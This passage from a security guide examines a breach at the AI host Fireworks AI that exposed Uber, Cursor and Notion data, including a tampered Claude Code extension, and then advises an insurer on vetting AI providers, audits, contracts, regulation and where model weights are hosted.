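Cursor used Fireworks to train and run models, and had given Fireworks an access key to a storage bucket for sharing data. The attackers got that key from Fireworks and copied what was in the bucket. The key was read-only, so they couldn't change or delete anything.

The bucket contained session traces, records of what Cursor's coding agent did for its users, such as the requests it received and the code it worked on. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* summarises the report Cursor published on 13 November. Most of the traces dated from 2025, and they came from people who hadn't turned on Privacy Mode, a setting that keeps a user's data out of training. They covered fewer than 0.05% of Cursor's users. Some contained API credentials in readable form, which affected fewer than 0.01% of customers. A credential can easily end up in a trace,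 for example when a user pastes in a key or the agent opens a settings file containing a password.

Those few credentials caused most of the damage. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that the attackers used them to enter online business tools that Cursor rents from other companies. There they found archived code, some support data, usage figures, summaries of some conversations, and other credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support staff. One likely explanation for why credentials from users' sessions opened Cursor's own tools is that Cursor's employees use the editor for their work, so some of their sessions were in the bucket too.

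Unlike Uber, Cursor noticed the intruders when its monitoring picked up unusual activity. The company revoked the key it had given Fireworks, replaced the exposed credentials and shut down some internal services as a precaution. But as with ConnectWise's customers, replacing the first stolen credential wasn't enough, because the attackers had already taken an internal credential that could publish extensions, the add-ons users install in the editor.

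On 29 October the attackers used the publishing credential to place altered copies of the Claude Code extension, which connects Anthropic's coding agent to the editor, in the cache that supplies Cursor's marketplace. Users received them as an ordinary update. Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026) reports that this lasted from roughly 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, or about 11 hours. Cursor then removed the copies and took the marketplace offline while rebuilding it. It notified customers on 30 October and blocked the last attacker activity it saw on 1 November, according to the Russian business site Инк.

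Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes the security firm Phorion's analysis of the extension. The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, without a click from the user. It added the attackers' key to the list that the user's computer accepts for SSH, a standard way to log in to a machine remotely. It then opened a connection to the attackers' server that gave them access to the computer, and kept that connection open after the user closed the editor. It also sent them the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like keys or passwords. From the names, the attackers could tell which computers were worth returning to.

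The remote login probably didn't work on many machines, because it needs SSH to be running and a mistake in the code often kept SSH from starting on Macs. Cursor also says that on most Mac and Windows computers the extension lacked the administrator rights it needed. Phorion warned against relying on this, because the attackers could log in to any Mac whose owner had already allowed remote login or did so later.

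Cursor said "at most 5,000 users" received the altered copies. Business Today's *Cursor flags malicious Claude Code extension, up to 5,000 users affected* quotes that phrase but also describes 5,000 people as confirmed victims, a stronger claim than Cursor made. There doesn't seem to be a public count of the computers the attackers entered.

Early reports also differ from Cursor's account of where the extension was. Phorion said it had found the malicious version on Open VSX, a public marketplace that Cursor and several other editors rely on. Cursor later said that the attackers had put the copies directly into its cache and that Open VSX had not been compromised. Cursor is probably right, since it could examine its own servers, and Phorion may have seen an Open VSX package that was delivered through Cursor's cache. The difference matters because a malicious copy on Open VSX could also have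 reached people who use other editors.

### Notion: transcripts that should not have been there

Notion ran open models on Fireworks to answer some requests inside its product. It also had Fireworks classify transcripts of chats with its assistant, Notion AI. The classifications went into Insights, a feature that shows a company's administrators how their staff use the assistant.

Fireworks contacted Notion on the evening of 2 November, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack*. At first the attackers appeared to have reached only synthetic test data, which contained no customer information. Notion still disconnected from Fireworks the next morning and deleted its files there. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the attackers might have reached real customer data. On 8 November it confirmed the final list, which included the transcripts,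 and Notion began contacting affected customers the next day.

Notion's decision to disconnect on 3 November was good because it came while the news still sounded harmless. It stopped the attackers from taking anything more by that route, though the earlier theft had probably happened ten days before.

The transcripts contained what users typed and what the assistant answered, but not the results of the tools it consulted. For the great majority of affected workspaces (areas shared by a team), the transcripts were not labeled with the author or workspace. A reader would have to work out whose they were from the text, which is sometimes easy because people mention their company or clients by name. Notion could evidently match them to customers, because it lets owners of affected workspaces review the data and members download their own chats.

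Some people had also pasted passwords and API keys into their chats. Thomas reports in *Notion AI* that on 11 November Notion revoked the keys to its own service that it found in the transcripts, and the next day alerted the companies that had issued the others. If the theft took place on 24 October, a thief had 18 days to use a Notion key before Notion revoked it. The thieves Wiz traced took only half an hour to start testing the keys they had stolen. Deleting a chat doesn't help once someone has copied it, so the user has to replace the key at the service that issued it.

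It is still unclear why Fireworks had the transcripts. Notion says Fireworks had agreed by contract not to retain its data, according to Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026). Fireworks says it found no impact on its inference services, which by default keep no data. Both statements could be true. Classification may have run in large batches through Fireworks' batch interface, which needs a stored file. Or someone at Fireworks may have copied transcripts to a development machine for testing, which would fit an intrusion that reached such machines. Neither company has confirmed either explanation.

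Notion says under 1% of its workspaces were affected. UA.News' *Fireworks AI cyberattack exposed Notion customer chats*, citing TechCrunch, instead reports about 1% of users. A workspace may belong to one person or to a company with thousands of staff, so the share of users affected could be much larger than the share of workspaces, or smaller. Notion's own wording is the better guide, but it doesn't show how many people were affected.

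### Whether one intrusion explains all three

As David points out, no public statement confirms that a single intrusion was behind all three thefts. The dates below come from the companies or press reports.

| | Uber | Cursor | Notion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers take the data | 7 October | No date reported | Probably 24 October |
| Fireworks notifies the customer | 9 October, after 2 days | No date reported | 2 November, after about 9 days |
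| Customer cuts the connection | 9 October, the same day | No date reported; apparently before the extension appeared on 29 October | 3 November, the next day |
| Customer tells its own users | 10 November (date of the letters) | 30 October, about the extension | 9 November |

Uber's data can only have been taken in the first intrusion, because the attackers were already in its storage on 7 October, more than two weeks before the attack through the cloud provider. Инк nevertheless presents all three cases as results of the later attack.

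The evidence on Notion fits the second intrusion better. UA.News, relaying TechCrunch's report on the chats, says the attackers reached Fireworks' development system through its cloud provider. Bloomberg also reported that Fireworks was working with Notion and Cursor to limit the consequences of the 24 October attack. But UA.News's longer article on Notion repeats Fireworks' description of the first intrusion, which used internal credentials. Fireworks was also still finding new damage from the first intrusion in November, so a late notice doesn't prove that the theft happened during the second.

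The attackers may have taken Cursor's key around 6 October, which would have given them about 23 days to get from the bucket to the marketplace, or on 24 October, which would have given them five. Five days is fast but not implausible, given how quickly Storm-0940 moved at ConnectWise's customers. The date matters for judging Fireworks' notice to Cursor, because a theft around 6 October would have left Fireworks more than three weeks to warn Cursor before the extension appeared.

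Fireworks attributes the activity to a financially motivated group engaged in LLMjacking. This fits the theft of secrets from evaluation jobs and the use of an extension that looks for the names of keys. Driving licences are no use for running a model, so the attackers may have taken them because they could or because another buyer wanted them. No group has claimed responsibility.

Fireworks also hasn't explained how the attackers first got its internal credentials. According to TechRadar, Uber's letter to drivers describes them as an employee's login. That description leaves open whether the employee fell for a fake sign-in page, had malware on a laptop or reused a password. The public accounts don't name the cloud provider or give the number of customers that lost datasets or models. A Fireworks spokesperson confirmed the unauthorised access but didn't answer Whittaker's questions about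 the incident.

### The control that would have shortened each path

Uber could have limited its loss most by deleting each licence from the shared storage as soon as Fireworks had finished with it. The attackers would then have found only the current batch. Uber hasn't disclosed how long it kept the files there, so it's unclear how far this would have reduced the total of 149,346 people. David recommends restricting a vendor's key to known network addresses. This is good practice in general, but it might not have helped here, because Uber's description suggests that the requests came through Fireworks' own systems.

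Cursor should have removed credentials from the traces before putting them in the bucket. Software can find strings that look like keys, though it misses some. The attackers would still have copied the traces, but by Cursor's account the credentials in them gave access to its business tools and eventually led to the marketplace. A key with narrower access would have helped less, because Cursor meant Fireworks to read everything in that bucket.

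Notion's contract already contained the right rule, but Notion lacked a way to enforce it. If every file it sent had been set to expire automatically, perhaps a day after the classification job finished, the attackers would have got only very recent chats or none. This works only where Notion can set the expiry date. If someone at Fireworks had copied transcripts to a development machine, only Fireworks could have deleted them.

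## Assessing a provider before giving it data or weights

A breach is easiest to limit before the provider has anything, because the customer can still withhold keys and files instead of having to revoke or delete them later. Most of the work is listing what the provider would hold, which systems its credentials would open, which other firms would get a copy, and how long everything would stay there. The customer then removes whatever the task doesn't need. It reviews audit reports and contract terms after that, because it can't judge whether a report covers its risks until it knows what they are.

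### Making the list

The list begins with assets. The insurer will easily remember the claims it sends in prompts, the training file and the finished adapter, but it is more likely to forget checkpoints, request logs, evaluation scores, attachments to support tickets, and its own billing records. The attackers at Fireworks took invoices too, and a thief can use an old invoice to write a convincing fake one.

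Next, the insurer lists every credential the provider would have and every system each one opens. David suggests asking what an AI vendor holds and what else it reaches. It also helps to ask whether the files behind each credential contain more credentials, as Cursor's did. The list should also include the keys the insurer would store on the provider's platform, such as a key to another AI company for evaluation jobs. The provider may not consider these keys its responsibility.

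The third part is subprocessors. Many providers publish a list of them, but these lists usually cover firms that handle customer data as part of the normal service. A cloud company that rents out development machines may be missing if the provider never expected it to hold customer data. In October 2025 Fireworks AI told customers that its vendors and subprocessors went through "rigorous due diligence", and a year later attackers reached its development machines through a cloud provider. The insurer should ask who hosts the machines the provider's engineers use for testing, and whether customer data can get onto them. A written answer gives the insurer something to enforce, even if it turns out to be wrong.

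Finally, each item needs a retention period, including the time that copies survive in backups. Suppose the insurer's list looks like this before and after trimming:

| Item | What an intruder could do with it | Other firms involved | Planned retention | After trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims sent as prompts | Read claimants' details and losses | Owner of the rented machines | 400 days in request logs | 30 days, with fewer fields |
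| Training file of 20,000 old claims | The same | Storage company | Until someone deletes it | Names removed; deleted when the job ends |
| Checkpoints and adapter | Rebuild the customised model | Storage company | 30 days | Final adapter downloaded; other copies deleted that day |
| Key to the insurer's storage | Open every file in the claims bucket | None | No expiry date | One folder, for the length of the job |
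| Key to a second AI company | Run models at the insurer's expense | The second AI company | No expiry date | A separate key with a spending limit |
| Support tickets | Read screenshots and pasted text | Maker of the ticketing software | Several years | No claims or keys in tickets |

For each row, the insurer asks whether the task would fail without that item. An engineer who will build the connection should help answer, because the purchasing department sees the contract and may never learn that an evaluation job needs a key.

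### Counting the records

A provider's retention period greatly affects how much customer data it holds. Suppose the insurer sends 5,000 claims a day. If the provider keeps each claim for 400 days, it eventually holds 2,000,000 of them. If it keeps each claim for 30 days, it holds 150,000, which is 92.5% fewer. The insurer gets the same summaries either way, since the model reads each claim once.

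Backups can undo some of the benefit of a short retention setting. If they keep each claim for another 35 days after the provider deletes the original, a provider with a 30-day setting stores each claim for 65 days and holds 325,000 claims at a time.

An intruder whom nobody notices also collects the claims that arrive in the meantime. If the provider keeps records for T days and the intruder stays for D days, the intruder can copy up to

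5,000 × (T + D)

claims. For a stay of 20 days, that makes 2,100,000 with 400-day retention and 250,000 with 30-day retention. Cutting retention to a single day still leaves 105,000. Once retention is down to a few weeks, catching the intruder sooner starts to matter as much as deleting sooner.

The insurer can also send less of each claim. Suppose a claim has 12 fields: name, home address, email address, phone number, date of birth, policy number, bank account, date of loss, description, amount claimed, photographs and the adjuster's notes. A summary needs only the date of loss, the description, the amount and the notes. The insurer sends those four fields with a random reference number to match each summary to its claim, and leaves out the other eight.

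| Retention | Claims held | Values held, 12 fields each | Values held, 5 fields each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 days | 2,000,000 | 24,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 30 days | 150,000 | 1,800,000 | 750,000 |
| 7 days | 35,000 | 420,000 | 175,000 |

People write names in the description and the notes, which are free text. Suppose the insurer runs software that removes names and addresses but misses something in 2% of claims. Of the 150,000 claims held, about 3,000 would still identify someone directly, compared with all 2,000,000 under the original plan. A few more people would be recognisable from the circumstances, such as the owner of a warehouse where a fire was reported in the local paper.

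In the autumn breaches, most of Notion's transcripts had no labels, which protected many users even though the text itself got out. Most of the traces in Cursor's bucket were at least nine months old by October 2026, judging by the dates in Network Security Magazine. A 30-day retention limit would have removed those traces, unless Fireworks still needed them for training. Cursor hasn't said whether it did.

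### What an analytics vendor held

Companies tend to assess an AI host more carefully than a web analytics vendor, but an analytics vendor can also hold identifying data about their users. OpenAI used Mixpanel to learn how people used the website where developers manage their accounts. In 2025, an attacker got into part of Mixpanel's systems and exported a dataset, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). The dataset may have included users' names, email addresses, rough locations, browsers and operating systems, the websites they had come from, and their user or organisation IDs at OpenAI.

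The dataset contained no chats, passwords or API keys, so OpenAI told customers they didn't need to replace anything. The danger was email fraud. In IT Pro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach*, Jake Moore of the security firm ESET explains that attackers could combine the details it did contain into convincing messages. An email that greets a developer by name and quotes their organisation's real ID looks a lot like one from OpenAI, and the developer may well hold a valuable API key.

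OpenAI also took more than three weeks to describe correctly who was affected. It first referred to users of its API, the interface that developers' programs call. On 19 December, it added that the data also covered some ChatGPT users who had submitted help-centre tickets or logged in to the developer site. OpenAI says it had notified all of them at the time of the first announcement, so the correction concerned its public description. Vendor inventories often have a similar gap because companies think of vendors by product ("Mixpanel is for the API"), while an analytics vendor collects data about anyone who opens a page that runs its code.

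Some of those fields look unnecessary for the purpose. A random number can distinguish visitors without a name or email address, and a country is often enough for location. If OpenAI had sent only those, the attacker would have got browsing statistics without names or email addresses. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began reviewing its other vendors' security, but even a more secure vendor could lose the same data if it received the same fields.

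### What audit evidence establishes

Most providers offer a few standard kinds of security evidence. The best known is the SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm examines a provider's controls against criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A control is a specific safeguard, such as a rule requiring managers to check each quarter who has access to production systems (the ones that serve customers).

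For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually between three months and a year. A Type I auditor mainly looks at how the provider has set up the quarterly check. A Type II auditor asks for records of the checks that should have taken place and reports any that are missing as exceptions. A Type II report is therefore much stronger evidence, particularly if the customer reads the exceptions.

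The insurer should ask for the full report, usually under a confidentiality agreement, because a badge on a website omits the useful parts. The report's system description shows which machines and services the auditor looked at. Many reports "carve out" the provider's own suppliers, so the auditor didn't test the controls those suppliers run. The report also lists the tasks the auditor assumed customers would do. If the insurer leaves an unrestricted key in the provider's secret store, the provider can still get a clean report, because limiting the key was the insurer's job.

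ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To get a certificate, an organisation has to identify its risks, choose controls, check that they work and correct what doesn't. An outside body issues the certificate, normally for three years with yearly visits in between. The certificate states its scope, which might be the whole company or a single service. A separate document, the statement of applicability, lists the controls the organisation uses and its reasons for excluding others. A customer needs both documents to see whether the certificate covers the service it plans to use, and with which controls.

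Fireworks AI had most of this evidence. In October 2025 it held a SOC 2 Type II report and was working towards three ISO certifications. By June 2026 it cited ISO 27001 as verification of its controls on access, encryption, incident response and vendor management. It also listed ISO 27701, which covers privacy, and ISO 42001, which covers responsible development of AI systems and is less relevant to theft. Four months later attackers used its internal credentials to read customers' secrets.

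Providers also hire specialists to try to break in, known as penetration testing, and give customers a summary. A good summary includes the dates, the systems tested, the number of serious findings and whether the testers confirmed the repairs. The access the testers started with matters most. Testers who start on the open internet without an account may find nothing, but an attacker with an employee's login already has much more access. The Fireworks intrusion reportedly began with such a login. The insurer should ask whether the testers also started with an ordinary employee's access and with another customer's.

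"Zero data retention" is a contract term or a product setting, and no standards body defines it. A SOC 2 auditor tests it only if the provider has included it among the controls in the report, so the insurer should ask whether the report covers it.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it commonly leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Suitable design of the controls on one date | Whether staff follow them; systems outside the description |
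| SOC 2 Type II | Whether the tested controls worked during a past period | Development machines outside the description; suppliers that the auditor carved out; keys the customer stores |
| ISO 27001 certificate | A working process for managing risks within a stated scope | Anything outside that scope; whether a particular customer's data is safe |
| Penetration-test summary | What skilled testers found in certain systems in a limited time | Systems they had no permission to attack; changes made since |
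| Zero-retention terms | A promise about prompts and outputs on named interfaces | Training files, evaluation jobs, stored secrets, metadata, and copies on development machines |

The insurer can use the last column to question the provider. It can ask whether the system description includes development machines, whether evaluation jobs run inside the audited system, and who at the provider can read a secret that a customer has stored. If the provider can't answer one of these questions, the insurer should assume that the evidence doesn't cover that point.

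### How far to rely on audits

There are good reasons to rely on audits. A customer such as an insurer can't inspect a provider's access records itself, and a provider with 10,000 customers can't let each of them try. One independent auditor can inspect the records once for all of them. Auditors ask for records as well as policies, so they catch ordinary failures such as accounts that still work after an employee has left. Preparing for the audit also makes a young company write down who is responsible for what. The lack of a SOC 2 Type II report is reason for suspicion if a provider has been selling to large businesses for years.

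One argument against relying on audits is that the provider pays the auditor and decides which systems the audit covers, so the least well-managed part of the company can be left out. Auditors also test samples from a period that has already ended, so an audit in spring can't cover a development machine that the provider rents in summer. Fireworks AI says it maintains its certifications through continuous monitoring and annual audits, but the breach still happened.

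That one breach doesn't prove that audits are useless. Testing whether they help would require comparing the breach rates of audited and unaudited providers, and there doesn't seem to be a public comparison for AI hosts. Even that would be hard to interpret, because audited firms tend to be larger and attract more attackers.

The stronger objection is that a good audit of a provider can only make a breach less likely, while the inventory of data it holds determines how much the insurer loses in one. Suppose a provider has a 2% chance of a breach each year and holds 2,000,000 of the insurer's claims. The insurer can expect to lose an average of 40,000 claims a year. Moving to a better-audited provider with half the risk cuts that to 20,000. Staying and reducing retention to 30 days, which leaves 150,000 claims there, cuts it to 3,000. These percentages are invented, and nobody can estimate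 them well for a real provider. But the insurer can calculate the effect of shorter retention exactly, without trusting anyone's report, provided the provider really deletes the data.

Audits are most useful for ruling providers out. A customer has good reason to go elsewhere if a provider has no SOC 2 Type II report, or if the report has a narrow scope or lists serious exceptions. A clean report does little to justify sending more data than the task needs.

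A provider can change between audits. Miller writes in *Cyber security* that most businesses still check their suppliers once a year with a questionnaire. He gives no figures, and he works for a firm that monitors AI systems, so he has an interest in more frequent checks. Still, a yearly questionnaire would have missed most of what changed at Fireworks between June and October. The insurer could revisit its inventory whenever it starts using a new feature, since that is when new data and keys reach the provider.

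### Contract terms that change the outcome

Many security clauses restate what a competent provider would do anyway, but a few can reduce the customer's losses by giving it information or rights it wouldn't otherwise have.

The notice period probably matters most. The event that starts it is as important as its length, because a provider can take weeks to confirm a breach. The joint advisory from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommends that contracts require managed service providers to report suspected as well as confirmed incidents, including those on the provider's own administrative networks. At Fireworks, a clause requiring notice within 24 hours of a suspected incident would have set the deadline on 7 October, the day the attackers opened Uber's storage. Uber might still have been too late to stop them, but notice two days later gave it no chance. Requiring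 notice of suspected incidents does produce some false alarms.

It also helps if the contract sets a separate deadline for handing over the details of a breach. Mixpanel learned of its intruder on 9 November 2025 and told OpenAI that it was investigating, but OpenAI couldn't examine the exported data until Mixpanel shared it on 25 November, 16 days later. A contract could require a first list of affected files within a few days, even if the list is incomplete.

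The customer also has to believe the notice. Genuine and fraudulent warnings often both tell people to change passwords or review their accounts. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports a OnePoll survey of 1,000 British adults in which 46% had questioned whether a message they received was genuine. Exclaimer, an email company that sells products for this problem, published the survey, but its advice to agree on a trusted channel beforehand is sensible and costs nothing. The contract can name a contact on each side and a phone number for checking notices.

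A customer needs access to the provider's logs to find out what happened to its files. The insurer's own logs show when the provider opened the insurer's storage, but only the provider's logs show who opened the copies on the provider's machines. The joint advisory recommends that customers be able to see an MSP's presence, activities and connections in their networks. The insurer can similarly ask an AI host for a searchable record of each time a person or program at the host read the insurer's files, delivered within a day or two of a request.

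A small customer will rarely get the right to send its own auditors, but it may get the full SOC 2 report each year, answers to written questions, and the investigators' findings after a breach. The findings are easy to overlook, but they are worth asking for because the public accounts of the Fireworks breach leave out most of what a customer would want to know.

Contracts usually either require the customer to approve each new subprocessor or let the provider announce it, often 30 days ahead, and allow the customer to object. Under the second arrangement, the customer's only remedy may be to leave, so the clause should let it leave without a penalty and get its data back. The clause should also cover any firm whose machines could hold customer data, whether for development or for the main service.

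"Deletion with proof" often means a signed letter, which is no better evidence than the original promise to delete. A better clause requires a list of the deleted files, checkpoints and adapters by identifier, the time of each deletion, and the date when the last backup expires. The insurer can compare that list with its own inventory and try to open a few of the deleted files. These checks won't reveal a copy that an engineer made elsewhere, but someone who has to sign a detailed list is more likely to look for one. Notion's contract only forbade retention and did not make anyone responsible for looking.

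Liability clauses commonly limit what the provider owes to one year's fees. Suppose the insurer pays £80,000 a year, and writing to each affected person and offering credit monitoring costs £3 per person. If a breach exposes one person for each claim, this would cost £450,000 for the 150,000 claims and £6 million for 2,000,000. The provider would owe £80,000 in both cases. Compensation can't make the claimants' details private again, but many customers negotiate a separate, higher limit for data breaches, which also gives the provider a financial reason to be careful. A young company may be unable to pay several large customers at once, so the insurer should ask what insurance the provider carries.

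If the provider refuses all of this, as large ones often do with small customers, the insurer can still decide what to send, and can drop eight fields without anyone's agreement.

### The rules on choosing and overseeing suppliers

Some of these terms are legal requirements, depending on where the customer is and what it does.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires | Status in late November 2026 |
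|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 28 | Organisations that have another firm process personal data | A careful choice of supplier and a contract with set terms | In force since 2018; Britain has its own version |
| DORA, Articles 28 to 30 | Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU | A register of technology suppliers, checks before signing, set contract terms, exit plans | In force since January 2025 |
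| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors | Security measures, including for direct suppliers | In force through national laws |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Larger MSPs, data centres and designated suppliers in Britain | Registration, security measures, incident reports | Still in Parliament |

Article 28 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is the most widely applicable legal requirement. A customer may use only suppliers that offer "sufficient guarantees" of appropriate protection. The supplier must follow the customer's documented instructions, get written authorisation before it brings in subprocessors, and delete or return the data when the service ends, as the customer chooses. It must also allow audits, and it remains liable to the customer if a subprocessor fails in its duties. The customer can cite a supplier's approved certification as evidence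 that the guarantees are sufficient, but certification alone is not enough.

So a European insurer already has a legal basis for several of the clauses above, but the article protects only personal data. A customised model that contains no personal data is at most a trade secret, and if a provider loses the weights, the customer depends largely on the contract.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers financial firms, including most insurers in the EU. Article 28 requires a firm to keep a register of all its contracts for technology services, assess each supplier before signing, and plan how to leave suppliers that support important functions. The firm stays fully responsible for its own compliance, whatever it outsources. Article 29 requires it to consider whether it depends too heavily on one supplier and whether a long chain of subcontractors would make oversight difficult.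 Article 30 lists what contracts must cover, including where the supplier stores data, how the firm gets it back, and the supplier's duty to help during an incident.

The strictest terms apply only to "critical or important functions". Contracts for these functions must give the firm and its regulators unrestricted rights to inspect and audit. The EU's detailed rules let firms use certifications and shared audits, but not rely on them alone over time. An insurer's use of a model to summarise claims might not count as critical, because adjusters could read the files themselves if the model were unavailable for a week. If the same model started deciding claims, the insurer would probably have to reclassify it and renegotiate the contract.

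NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive, covers 18 critical sectors. Slaughter and May's *What will the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill mean for your organisation* notes that these include managed service providers. The directive also covers cloud providers, which may include many AI hosts. Organisations covered by NIS2 must consider the weaknesses specific to each direct supplier. Practice varies between countries because each writes the directive into its own law.

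Britain's equivalent is still before Parliament. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that the bill entered the Commons in November 2025 and the Lords in June 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords will return to the bill on 7 December. IT Pro's *How the Cybersecurity and Resilience Bill could impact MSPs* reports that it would cover managed service providers with at least 50 staff and turnover above €10 million, or about 1,100 firms. In Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan gives an outsourced IT help desk as an example of a managed service, so the bill would cover the kind of firm involved in the Marks and Spencer attack.

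The bill's definition of a managed service fits AI hosts less well. Mondaq's *United Kingdom Proposes Changes In The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* summarises it as ongoing management of a customer's IT systems by a provider that connects to them or otherwise gets access. A host that only answers prompts doesn't do that. A fine-tuning provider with a key to the insurer's storage has access but doesn't manage the insurer's systems. Such firms could still come under the rules in other ways. British law already covers larger cloud services, the bill adds most data centres of one megawatt or more, and regulators could designate a host as a "critical supplier" if its failure would seriously disrupt an essential service. NIS2 doesn't give regulators the power to designate individual suppliers.

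The British Treasury can also designate companies as critical third parties, which places some of their services to the financial sector under joint oversight by the Bank of England and two other regulators. It designated five more companies in November 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. The government expects the number of designations to stay small, so most AI hosts will remain outside this oversight.

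Sources disagree on whether the bill would make providers warn their customers. Mondaq says Britain won't require this. Business Quarter, writing after the November debate, describes a duty on managed service providers, digital service providers and data centres to identify customers who have probably been harmed and send them the relevant details. Business Quarter's account is probably right, since it is newer and more specific. But the duty would start only after the provider had filed its full report with the regulator, which could be up to 72 hours after it learned of the incident. Fireworks took about that long to tell Uber, which was too late to prevent the theft.

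The bill may also change again. Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*, reported in August that the government was considering a ban on buying from risky vendors. Even after the bill passes, many of its reforms will need further regulations before they apply, according to Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. Until then, a British customer that wants to hear about a breach within a day has to put that in the contract.

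## Choosing where model weights run and who holds the keys

A provider needs readable weights in memory to run a model, whatever the contract says about keeping them afterwards. A customer can leave the model in the provider's account, run it in its own cloud account, use confidential computing at the provider, or buy its own machines. This choice determines who can read the weights on disk, on the network and in memory, and how much equipment and staff the customer pays for.

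### Four places to run one model

Suppose the insurer has fine-tuned all 70 billion weights of an open model. At two bytes per weight, the fine-tuned model takes up 140 gigabytes (GB).

| Arrangement | Who can read the weights in storage | In transit | While running | Cost and work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's account | The provider, and anyone with its credentials | The provider, at both ends | The provider | Often billed by use; little to maintain |
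| Customer's own cloud account | The customer, and usually the cloud company | The same two, at either end | The customer, and the cloud company if it breaks its own rules | Rented machines, busy or idle; engineers to set up and patch them |
| Confidential computing at the provider | Whoever holds the decryption key | Whoever holds the decryption key | Software inside the protected machine, and possibly someone who can open the server | Rented machines, some lost speed, a checking system to maintain |
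| Customer's own hardware | The customer | The customer | The customer | Purchase, power, repairs, physical security, staff |

Running the model in the provider's account is usually cheapest because customers share machines. The insurer needs 5,000 claim summaries a day of about 250 tokens each, and a machine that generates 1,000 tokens a second can produce those 1.25 million tokens in 21 minutes. If the insurer uses an adapter, the provider can sell the machine's remaining time to other customers. With a fully fine-tuned model, the insurer has to pay for an idle machine or start it once a day and shut it down afterwards.

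If the insurer runs the model in its own cloud account, its requests need not pass through the AI provider. Poolside, which sells AI coding tools, offers something similar. In its older set-up on Amazon's cloud, requests travelled over a private link instead of the internet, and the customer's own keys encrypted stored data. Newer installations can run models on the customer's own cluster of GPUs, the processors that do most of a model's arithmetic. An intruder at the AI company then can't reach the customer's prompts, unless the company keeps a login for support. But the cloud company still runs the machines, and the customer takes over jobs the provider used to do, such as installing security updates and keeping storage buckets closed to the public.

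Buying hardware removes the cloud company too. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) prices an NVIDIA H100 GPU with 94 GB of memory at about $30,000. The insurer's model needs two, so the GPUs come to $60,000, or about $55 a day over three years, not counting the rest of the server, electricity and staff. The insurer also needs a plan for when a GPU fails.

A company's own hardware isn't automatically safer than a provider's. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, written by an employee of Ritual, a company that builds on confidential computing, describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control. The insurer's server room probably has only a badge reader on the door. If nobody at the insurer watches the systems at night, an intruder may also go unnoticed for longer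 there than at a good provider. Using its own hardware makes most sense for a company that already runs servers well.

### What a large cloud host's rules allow

Amazon's Bedrock service sells access to models from many developers. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the Bedrock team keeps a separate account for each developer in each region and copies the developer's software into it. Developers can't enter these accounts, so they can't see the logs or customers' prompts and answers. Breaking into a developer's systems therefore wouldn't give attackers access to them.

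However, the Bedrock team operates those accounts, and AWS sometimes looks at what passes through them. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting that lets AWS keep inputs and outputs for its staff to review. Some developers require this review as a condition of using their models. AWS does the review inside its own systems and doesn't pass the content to the developer. AWS says it doesn't review customers' content for models without this requirement.

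The settings also change. In June 2026, AWS still listed a mode that let Bedrock share customers' data with developers, and required customers to accept it for certain models. AWS has since marked that mode as legacy. It now retains traffic for some models for up to 30 days for automated abuse detection, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Customers in one programme for large companies are exempt until 31 December 2026, after which AWS will retain their traffic too. AWS plans to let those customers hold the encryption keys and supply the storage for the retained data.

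A customer can easily pick the wrong setting. On Bedrock's Responses interface, turning off storage stops the customer from retrieving old answers, but AWS may still keep copies for safety checks. To guarantee that nothing is retained, the customer has to set the retention mode to "none" and use a model that permits it. The insurer should therefore check retention for each model it uses, and again when it changes models.

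### What a customer-held key protects

Most hosts let customers control the key that encrypts their stored files. Typically, the storage system encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with the customer's master key. The master key may be stored in the cloud company's key service, where the customer decides who can use it, or in a device on the customer's premises. Either way, the host has to request the data key each time it loads the model.

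Encrypting the weights with a key the insurer controls protects them from anyone who gets the files without the key, such as a thief who copies a backup or someone who buys a discarded disk. The key service also records each request for the key, so the insurer can see that someone loaded its model at three in the morning. If the insurer withdraws the key, the host can't load the model again.

Even if the weights are stored encrypted, the host's software decrypts them before running them, because GPUs compute on unencrypted numbers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) points out that during normal use, anyone with enough privileges can read the weights, prompts and answers in the host's memory, including an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account. An intruder who controls the program that loads the model may not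 need to read memory. They can request the data key from the key service, which will grant what looks like a routine request, as Uber's storage did.

Revoking the key also does not stop a copy of the model that is already running. The decrypted weights stay in the machine's memory, so the model keeps answering and an intruder can keep copying them until the insurer shuts down the machine as well.

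Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it, would solve the problem in principle. Chrapek and colleagues report that it can make a calculation up to 10,000 times slower. At that rate, an answer that normally takes two seconds would take about five and a half hours. For now, the practical alternative is to decrypt the weights only where the host can't ordinarily read them.

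### Confidential computing step by step

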